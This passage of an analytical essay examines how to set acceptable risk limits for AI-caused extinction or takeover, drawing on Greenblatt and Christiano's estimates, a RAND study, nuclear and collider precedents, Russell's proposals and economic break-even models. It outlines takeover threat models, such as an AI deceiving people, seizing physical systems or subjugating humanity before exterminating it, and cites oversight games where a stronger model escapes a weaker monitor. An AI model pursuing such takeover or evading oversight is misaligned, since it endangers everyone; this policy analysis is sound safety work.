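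Another reply to Greenblatt's estimates argues that a middling death toll is unlikely. Its author expects people to fight back as soon as the oceans start to warm, and thinks they would either stop the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, a 63% chance of fewer deaths, and a 29% chance of near-total disaster. These estimates are close to the all-or-nothing split that would make Yudkowsky's loose wording harmless. But the 29% includes futures in which a few people live on in captivity, which are not extinction. The airliner comparison is also only suggestive, since there are thousands of crashes to study and no AI takeovers.

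Greenblatt says that whether takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction should not change most people's actions much, since takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano says something similar about billions of deaths. But the difference can decide whether a system meets a target defined as literal extinction. Suppose assessors agree that a system has a 4% chance of taking over. Its extinction risk from takeover is 1% if takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, and 3.6% if that chance is 90%. The system would pass a 2% extinction limit on the first estimate and fail it on the second, and the choice between them depends on disputed claims about alien trade and the psychology of machines that have not been built. Assessors would not have to settle that dispute if the limit applied to takeover itself.

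### How hard it is to kill everyone

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. According to Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

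They found none in nuclear war. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but their explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic but that some people would survive.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer cites an estimate that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to find and kill isolated communities after the outbreak. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report's conclusion that the researchers could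 not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. An actor that secretly manufactured enough of certain potent greenhouse gases could make the planet too hot to live on. The researchers called this a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would add to it.

In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and keep running after its human maintainers died. The researchers considered extinction implausible in these scenarios unless someone deliberately aimed for it. But they warned that an attacker could combine methods, so a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving towns. A much smaller population would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so extinction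 might come long after the attack.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that RAND tested the wrong sequence of events. It argues that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control of humanity after killing a similar share could cause extinction later by any method, without hurrying. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people already know.

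The objection is a good reason not to treat the RAND findings as a general estimate of extinction risk. The study is much more informative about a sudden attack with familiar weapons, where it gives solid physical reasons to expect survivors. It also shows how the candidate events differ, since an attack that killed 99.99% of people would meet a target that requires only a surviving population, despite nearly eight billion deaths.

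### The case for and against bare survival

A target that covers only extinction has three advantages. Apart from odd cases such as uploads, it is clear whether any humans are alive, while people will argue for decades about whether humanity has lost "meaningful influence". Governments with opposed interests could sign an agreement about extinction without first agreeing on what a good future looks like, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. The target also focuses attention on the outcome that nobody can reverse.

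But the target is also easy to meet in ways that nobody wants. An AI that kept a few thousand people in a sealed shelter and used the rest of the planet for itself would meet it permanently. So would an AI that ruled over eight billion comfortable people who could never again change anything important. If engineers treat bare survival as the goal, they might work on making an AI spare people after a takeover instead of preventing the takeover. That would be little comfort, since Greenblatt expects enormous loss of life even though he thinks extinction is unlikely.

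A target that limits takeover instead of extinction no longer accepts outcomes where people survive in captivity, but it misses deaths that don't involve a takeover. Christiano guesses a 20% chance of mass death, and 9 points of that come from causes other than a takeover. A limit on "takeover, or the death of most people from any AI-related cause" would cover both, and on his guesses the risk would be 31%.

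Two limits might work better than one. A government could set a very low limit on the risk of extinction and a somewhat higher one on the risk of takeover or mass death, and require developers to meet both. This would keep extinction as a clear event that everyone accepts as a failure, while preventing a developer from passing just because a small group of people would survive. Slow forms of disempowerment would still be mostly uncovered, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when ordinary delegation to AI becomes permanent.

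### One system, one year or the whole transition

A 1% limit may apply to each deployment, to each year, or to the whole transition to advanced AI. The difference is large because risks accumulate. Suppose every deployment has a 1% chance of causing extinction if everyone has survived the earlier ones. Humanity then survives twenty deployments with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the total risk is about 18%. In general, for *n* deployments that each carry a risk *p*,

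total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same formula works for years. A risk of 1% a year gives a total risk of about 39% over fifty years. Multiplying the individual risk by the number of deployments or years would give 20% and 50% respectively, which is too high because it counts some extinctions after humanity has already died out. The difference is small when the total risk is small.

A limit on each deployment is the easiest to administer because a regulator can assess one system at a time, but it obscures the total risk. If five companies each release four systems at 1% risk per system, each company can report a combined risk of just under 4%, although the total risk to humanity is 18%. Developers can also influence what counts as a deployment. A company could combine four updates into one release and face one assessment instead of four.

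A yearly limit covers all the releases in a given year, but the total risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. At 0.02% a year, the total would be about 1% over fifty years and 2% over a hundred. A yearly limit also needs a rule for delayed harm. If an AI takes irreversible control in 2030 and people die out in 2090, the risk counts toward 2030, since that was the last year anyone could have prevented the deaths. Greenblatt counts an extinction only if a takeover causes it within 300 years. A developer who counted only deaths in the first year after release would greatly underreport the risk from any system that could wait longer before causing harm.

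A limit on risk over the whole transition comes closest to what people care about, which is whether humanity survives it. It also covers AI systems built by other AI systems. Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and 7 of those percentage points come from cases where the AI that humans build doesn't take over but a later AI, built by that AI, does. If the limit applied to each deployment instead, a developer could leave out those 7 points by assessing only its own product.

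### Splitting a fixed budget

Anyone who sets a limit on extinction risk for the whole transition must divide it among deployments. If the limit is 1% and twenty deployments share it equally, each may add about 0.05%, a twentieth of what a 1% limit per deployment would allow. If there are forty deployments instead and each adds 0.05%, the total is about 2%, twice the limit.

Regulators could divide the allowed risk unequally. They might allow 0.01% to each of nineteen modest systems and reserve about 0.81% for one exceptionally important system, perhaps one that could end the period of danger. They would have to be confident they could recognise that system, and every developer would have an incentive to claim that its own system qualified.

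If nobody knows how many systems there will be, each release could receive half of the remaining risk budget, so the first gets 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on. The total then never exceeds 1%, however many releases follow. But the tenth release may carry only about 0.001%, so the scheme favors the earliest systems and nearly prohibits later ones, even when the later ones would be safer and more useful.

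All these schemes need a single risk limit shared by every developer. If the limit is 1% and one company uses 0.9%, the others together have about 0.1% left. A developer that reported only marginal risk, meaning the risk its system adds beyond what rivals would create anyway, could claim to have used almost none of the limit while the total kept rising.

### When the risks are linked

The total of 18% for twenty deployments depends on each one carrying a 1% risk after the earlier ones have gone well. Assessors often instead have a 1% estimate for each system made before any of them is released, and the total then depends on how the failures are related.

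Twenty systems might all use the same alignment method, with a 1% chance that the method has a fatal flaw. If it does, the first release kills everyone. If it doesn't, every release is safe. Each system has a 1% chance of being lethal, but the total risk is also 1%, because the other nineteen releases add no risk. At the other extreme, if at most one of the twenty systems can be lethal, and each has a 1% chance of being that one, the risks add up to 20%. If failures are independent, the total risk is about 18%.

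A less extreme case is probably closer to the real uncertainty about AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and no release is dangerous, and a 10% chance that it is hard and every release carries a 10% risk. At the start, the average risk per release is again 1%. The total risk over twenty releases is 10% of 1 − 0.9²⁰, which is about 9%, half the figure for unrelated failures. If humanity survives all twenty, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 10% to about 1.3%, and the risk of the next release falls to about 0.13%.

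That kind of learning is valuable, but it works only if the earlier systems were capable enough to do harm. Surviving twenty weak chatbots is little evidence that we would survive a superintelligence because, as Yudkowsky warned, good behaviour might not carry over to a powerful system. A regulator who lowered the estimated risk after every harmless release could be most confident just before the first dangerous one.

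Earlier deployments can also make later ones riskier. Once hospitals, armies and power grids depend on AI, a misbehaving system may be harder to switch off. If the first ten releases carry a 1% risk each and the next ten carry 2% for this reason, the total rises to about 26%. An assessor who examined each system alone, as if it were being released into today's world, would miss this increase.

Shared flaws have the opposite effect when a catastrophe requires several systems to fail together. Suppose two AI systems guard against each other, and people die only if both fail. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the risk is 0.01%. If both are copies of one model and always fail together, the risk is 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions which rely on shared models and infrastructure may suffer such linked failures. An assessor who learns that twenty systems share a design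 therefore needs to know whether one failure is enough to cause the disaster before she can decide whether to raise or lower the total risk.

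## Setting the number from risks accepted elsewhere

A government that has defined the event and the period still needs to set an acceptable probability. It could start with a danger that society already accepts and lower the accepted probability in proportion to how many more people an extinction would kill.

Suppose a regulator allows a factory a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill eight people. Extinction would kill a billion times as many, so the matching limit is a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. In general, if society accepts a probability *p* of killing *n* people, the limit for an event that kills *N* people is

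*p* × *n* / *N*.

The formula keeps the expected number of deaths the same in both cases. It assumes that eight billion deaths together are exactly eight billion times as bad as one, and that the factory and the AI offer comparable benefits. Both assumptions are disputable, but physicists have twice had to decide how much risk of ending the world was acceptable, and both times they did less arithmetic than this beforehand.

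### Compton's three in a million

Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, checked whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent uses the story as his first example of a scientist setting such a limit.

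Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated the number. The Los Alamos report gave physical arguments against a runaway reaction but no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Bethe criticised the figure as an estimate, not as a limit. Kent thinks Compton probably stated the limit, since Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to risk human extinction. If so, he considered this risk just about tolerable to get the bomb during a world war. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The magazine's readers apparently did not protest.

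Retellings have also changed the number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure. The Ukrainian site dev.ua gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Even in Buck's version, the limit was one man's opinion, formed in wartime and made public fourteen years later, so it is weak evidence of what society accepts.

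### The collider and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would absorb every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if strange matter was stable, if negatively charged lumps of it existed, and if the collider made one. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against all three conditions.

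Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence beyond theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year run, ranging from about 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Dar and colleagues instead used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive a main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

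Both groups at first presented bounds like these as enough reassurance on their own. The first version of the Busza paper had bounds ten times weaker and described even a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years grows to about 1 over 500 million years, so it places no limit on the risk over that period.

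Kent guesses, plausibly, that able physicists made this mistake because they were reassured by a calculation that assumed the collider was almost certain to destroy the Earth. Under that assumption, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. If the collider instead has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets drops to one, and the Moon's chance of survival rises to e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's survival therefore refutes near-certain disaster but is little evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

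After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language and declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

### Bounds and estimates

A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means that the evidence excludes any higher risk, given the assumptions. Kent stresses that the true risk from the collider could be zero, and would be zero if current physics is right. Compton's reported figure, by contrast, was an estimate of the risk itself, and he compared that estimate with his limit.

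Kent judges a bound by assuming that the risk is as high as the bound allows. If people would refuse to go ahead at that risk, the bound alone does not justify going ahead. It might when combined with other arguments, but these are rarely independent of it. The Moon argument, for example, relied on assumptions about how strangelets behave, so a mistake in the underlying physics could have undermined both the theoretical case and the bound.

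By the same rule, a regulator with a 1% limit should turn down an AI developer who can show only that the risk of extinction is below 5%. The true risk might be nil, but the developer's evidence would be too weak to show that it is within the limit. Even a 5% bound would be an achievement for AI, though. The 10% and 25% figures that AI executives quote are estimates, not upper bounds, and superintelligence has no natural record like the Moon's 4.5 billion years from which to derive a bound.

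### From 120 deaths to 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Most people ignore a personal risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent multiplies that risk by the six billion people then alive and gets 120 expected deaths. The most cautious Moon bound, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000 expected deaths.

To show that these products matter, he asks what would have happened if the collider were certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through radiation. It clearly would not have received permission, and he guesses that most people would put the acceptable number below ten. Risk-averse people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. For them, if 6 billion deaths are at least 50 million times as bad as 120 deaths, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people.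 By this reasoning, a risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, which requires a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The leader of the panel that examined collider risk for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. Häggström shares some of that worry, but the probability in Kent's collider example, 2 × 10⁻⁸, is not very extreme. Aviation engineers work with smaller probabilities every day. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻⁸ by six billion people gives 120 expected deaths, and anyone who rejects that calculation has to explain why a gamble with six billion lives at those odds deserves less concern than the certain loss of 120.

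Kent then turns to existing rules. Britain's radiation-protection authority required operators of solid nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of serious harm below 10⁻⁵ a year, and to continue reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. These limits protected the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred. A typical accident would kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as typical. Killing six billion people is 1.2 billion times worse than killing five, and dividing 10⁻⁶ by 1.2 billion gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

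Kent treats 10⁻¹⁵ a year as a ceiling, since risk aversion and counting future lives would both lower it. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of a hundred years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at one time. The limit would then fall to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admits that counting future lives is controversial. He suggests that readers ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone on a planet that stayed habitable. Those who think it would not be can keep the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

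Some of Kent's critics called such limits impossibly strict. He replied that Brookhaven could almost certainly have tightened its bounds a great deal through more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. He was more sympathetic to the complaint that he had left out the benefits of research, which might save many future lives. But he pointed out that an argument from benefits would show that a risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible, and nobody had made that argument for the collider.

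### What nuclear and aviation regulators allow

Kent started from nuclear waste, but he could have reached a different number by starting from another industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits from several industries. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. In American civil aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

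The aviation figure looks far stricter, mainly because an hour is a short time. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year could have one such failure every ten years and still meet the limit. An AI system that ran continuously with a 10⁻⁹ chance per hour of causing extinction would have a risk of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, equivalent to 70,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Anyone who borrows a limit also has to convert its unit of exposure.

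The British nuclear limits raise another problem because they concern the risk to an individual. An AI with a 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of killing everyone would give each person a risk that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable, but it would also mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. An individual limit works for a power station because relatively few people live close enough to be in serious danger. Applied to AI without a correction for the number of people exposed, it would let the developer expose all of humanity to the risk allowed for the station's nearest neighbours.

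Engineers limit the risk of large accidents with a frequency–number (F–N) curve, which sets a maximum frequency for each death toll and permits fewer events as the toll rises. Suppose a curve allows accidents that kill ten people with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year. If the permitted probability is inversely proportional to the death toll, an event that killed eight billion people could have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ a year. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the death toll, to reflect an aversion to large disasters, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻²³ a year.

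The slope of the curve therefore changes the answer by a factor of nearly a billion. Regulators can argue sensibly about the slope between ten and a thousand deaths, because they know what such accidents look like and what preventing them costs. They have no experience or precedent to go on between a thousand and eight billion deaths, where the curve is a straight-line extrapolation.

### Figures proposed for AI

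Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, proposed the best-known limit of this kind. In an interview for Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He gave a similar figure in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

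Russell's nuclear argument starts from a strict limit of one in ten million a year for a meltdown. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of 10⁻⁴ a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is a thousand times looser, though the two figures may not cover quite the same accident. Applied to the American limit, Russell's reasoning would allow an extinction risk of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ a year. But he adjusts remarkably little for the scale of the disaster, making the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, and scaling Russell's meltdown limit in proportion would give 10⁻¹³ a year.

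Kent reports that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ a year and might well wipe out humanity, which puts the annual extinction risk between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. People involved in collider policy had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this. Kent is unpersuaded. He argues that a company that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more, and will probably kill everyone now alive within 120 years. He also notes that people may learn to deflect asteroids, which would make the background risk avoidable. He concedes that many thoughtful people accept the test.

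Russell's figures for how far AI exceeds his limit are less consistent, though all are enormous. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures differ partly because he compares a yearly limit with estimates such as 25%, which cover the whole transition to advanced AI. If that 25% were spread evenly over twenty-five years, it would be about 1.1% a year, or roughly a million times the limit of one in 100 million.

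OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony, and The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the company's filing called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". OpenAI was objecting to his estimate of the danger, not to his limit. A developer that believed its system was harmless could accept that limit, though it might object if asked for evidence.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, co-wrote the paper by Engels and colleagues, which defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. The constant is an estimate rather than a limit, like the figure Compton compared with his limit. The paper cites American safety limits for aircraft and reactors as its motivation but proposes no limit for AI.

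The paper studies games in which a weaker AI model tries to keep a stronger one in check. When the stronger model was ahead by 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in a debate, where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark says he calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and he wants companies to make similar calculations before they release such systems. The games are simplified, and the models were only playing the part of an escaping AI, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the real probability. Even if a company calculated its Compton constant perfectly, it would still need a limit to compare it with.

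### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

Nuclear and aviation regulators can partly check whether a plant or an aircraft meets its limit. Pumps, valves and engines fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability, and investigators study every crash. Advanced AI has no such record. Russell himself testified that it is very difficult to put a percentage on the risk because nobody understands how the systems work. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may proceed, and they worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

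They still recommend setting limits, because a number can be useful before anyone can measure the risk precisely. A company could use the limit to work out which AI abilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. 10⁻⁸ could be the right limit even if nobody could demonstrate that an AI system meets it.

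The harm from these industries is also bounded. A plane crash may kill several hundred people, but the airline can then ground the fleet and engineers can fix the fault. Much of aviation's safety comes from investigating past accidents. Russell compares advanced AI to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands, so it has to work perfectly for ever without having been tested. A limit designed for disasters that society can recover and learn from is probably too loose for extinction, which is a reason to set the limit lower than the number of deaths alone suggests.

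The third difference, which has the opposite implication, is that an AI company that holds back may not make anyone safer. If Brookhaven had never switched on its collider, physicists would have lost some knowledge, but everyone would have been as safe as before. Fortune (2026) quotes Russell as saying that each chief executive of the main AI companies wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", since competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive. Compton may have seen his choice similarly, as he was weighing the danger of the bomb against the danger of a war fought without it.

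This problem is worse for a company than for a government. A regulator with authority over every developer can refuse them all, and then not proceeding is nearly as safe as it was at Brookhaven, although people would forgo the benefits of AI. Russell wants governments to do this. In September 2026 he told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that AI needs "a barrier across the track", which a developer may cross only after showing that its system is safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. If no government can enforce such a barrier, the limits borrowed from other industries lose much of their authority, because in those industries somebody can enforce one.

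### Why the results are so far below 50%

The limits in the table all concern a global catastrophe and are far below the 50% that Yudkowsky and Soares used as their minimal goal. The last column applies each limit to today's population of eight billion.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported by Buck | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the bomb tests | 24,000 |
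| Russell, from meltdowns and asteroids | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year | 8 to 80 a year |
| Kent, from one expected death | Well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the experiment | Well below 1 |
| Kent, from radiation rules | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 years |
| Kent, with future lives | Well below 10⁻²² a year | Fewer than 1 in a trillion years |

Kent's lowest figure is about 22 factors of ten below 50%. Almost six of those come from the radiation rule he started from, 10⁻⁶ a year. Correcting for the number of people killed adds about nine, and counting future generations adds another seven.

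Someone could reject both corrections by arguing that adding up deaths on this scale is meaningless and that people who will never exist cannot lose anything. The limit would then return to 10⁻⁶ a year, or 0.01% over a century, which is still 5,000 times lower than 50%. The remaining difference comes from what each side assumes would happen otherwise. The radiation rules assume that people living near a proposed waste site would be safe if nobody built it. Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that if nobody launched a moderately dangerous AI, a rival would soon launch one almost certain to kill everyone.

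## Setting the number by weighing benefits and the alternative of not building

Limits borrowed from nuclear power and aviation don't account for how much good a superintelligence might do. Someone who expects it to cure most diseases could reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects only faster economic growth. Economists weigh the benefits against the risk by calculating a break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which building the AI is exactly as good as not building it.

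### The break-even formula

Suppose extinction has a value of 0, life without the AI has a value of U₀, and life with an AI that works as intended has a value of U₁. If the AI has a probability *p* of causing extinction, the expected value of building it is (1 − *p*)U₁. That is greater than U₀ only if

*p* < 1 − U₀/U₁.

If the AI would make life 10% better, U₁ = 1.1U₀ and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If it would make life twice as good, the break-even risk is 50%.

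We can also use the formula in reverse to find the benefit that would justify a given limit. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk, his "Faust parameter", in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is the break-even risk if those answers would make life about 2% better. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year adds up to one in a million over a century, which would be the break-even risk only if superintelligence improved life by a millionth. Hardly anyone expects the benefit to be that small, so people who support such a low limit must reject part of the calculation, perhaps by giving great weight to future generations or by denying that benefits can justify the risk at all.

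A 10% improvement on this scale is larger than it sounds, because zero on the scale is death. Few people would accept a 9% chance of dying for a 10% pay rise. To use the formula, we need to know how much extra wealth raises the value of a life on this scale.

### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. These payments imply that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones therefore gives a year at today's living standard a value of 6, in units where a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01.

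The value of larger gains depends on a number called the coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, the value of a year is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Every doubling then adds the same amount, about 0.7, without limit. With a coefficient of 2, the value is 7 − 1/*c*, which never reaches 7 however rich people become. Applying the break-even formula to Jones's figures gives these limits for a single gamble:

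| Consumption if the AI works | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 8% |

The three columns nearly agree about a doubling of wealth, which people have experienced. They disagree completely about infinite wealth, which nobody has.

Jones asks how long people should keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. At today's living standard, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained from another year of use, so people should continue. As they grow richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to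 consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times annual consumption.

With a coefficient of 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a total extinction risk of about 33%. With a coefficient of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Doubling the estimated yearly risk from 1% to 2% lowers the acceptable total to zero. They should then never start, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain.

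The choice also depends on income. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times annual consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. A 2% yearly risk is then as bad for that person as losing 5% of their consumption, so they would use the AI, while an average American would switch it off.

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. They assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge. If AI takes over the important decisions and shares human goals, growth rises to 30%. If its goals are wrong, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk varies enormously with the coefficient of risk aversion:

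| Coefficient | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, so 0.28% is their main result. They also find that the planner would build the AI even if extinction were certain to follow the takeover, as long as it came at least 196 years later, because discounting gives such distant losses almost no weight. But if the danger grows with the economy and nobody corrects the AI's goals in response, the planner would never build the AI, because the extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to welfare while the yearly risk keeps rising.

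Jones's figures give a limit of 14% with a coefficient of 2, while Growiec and Prettner get only 0.28% even though their coefficient of 1.5 is less cautious. Most of the difference comes from how they value being alive. Growiec and Prettner give life at bare subsistence a value of zero. Their published results match a calculation in which today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, roughly as if a person could subsist on a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Changing only this value in their model to Jones's raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

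Jones's value of life may be too low. It comes from the prices people put on small risks to themselves, and they might pay far more to prevent the death of everyone they know. But the 0.28% figure depends on both realistic risk aversion and a value of life about 70 times higher than the one Jones infers from people's behaviour.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty and struggles with harms nobody can quantify. They mention robust decision-making, an alternative from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures instead of calculating the best choice for one. A 0.0001% risk would be acceptable in all four rows of the table above, and a 10% risk in only two. A government that did not know which row was right could reasonably prefer a limit that is acceptable in most of them.

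### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below break-even can still be worth reducing if people could do so cheaply. Jones's 2025 paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, examines this question. His earlier figures suggest spending a great deal. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

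Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with a coefficient of 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The calculation assumes an economy growing at 30% a year, so this sacrifice means reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. By this calculation, it would be worth waiting seven years for the boom if that removed the risk.

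### Counting lives saved

People expect benefits from AI besides extra wealth. Jones finds that an AI that reduces ordinary mortality can make large extinction risks acceptable even to people with high risk aversion. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does, and the risk and the benefit can both be measured in years of life.

Bostrom builds his whole analysis on this benefit. His 97% limit is the break-even formula with 40 years of remaining life as U₀ and 1,400 years as U₁. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about distant years. With a constant yearly risk of death and a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as an expected 40, so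 the limit drops from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom planned a second analysis that included future generations but set it aside, warning that it would matter to any overall judgement. In a reply to readers, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Despite these caveats, Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

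### When future generations count

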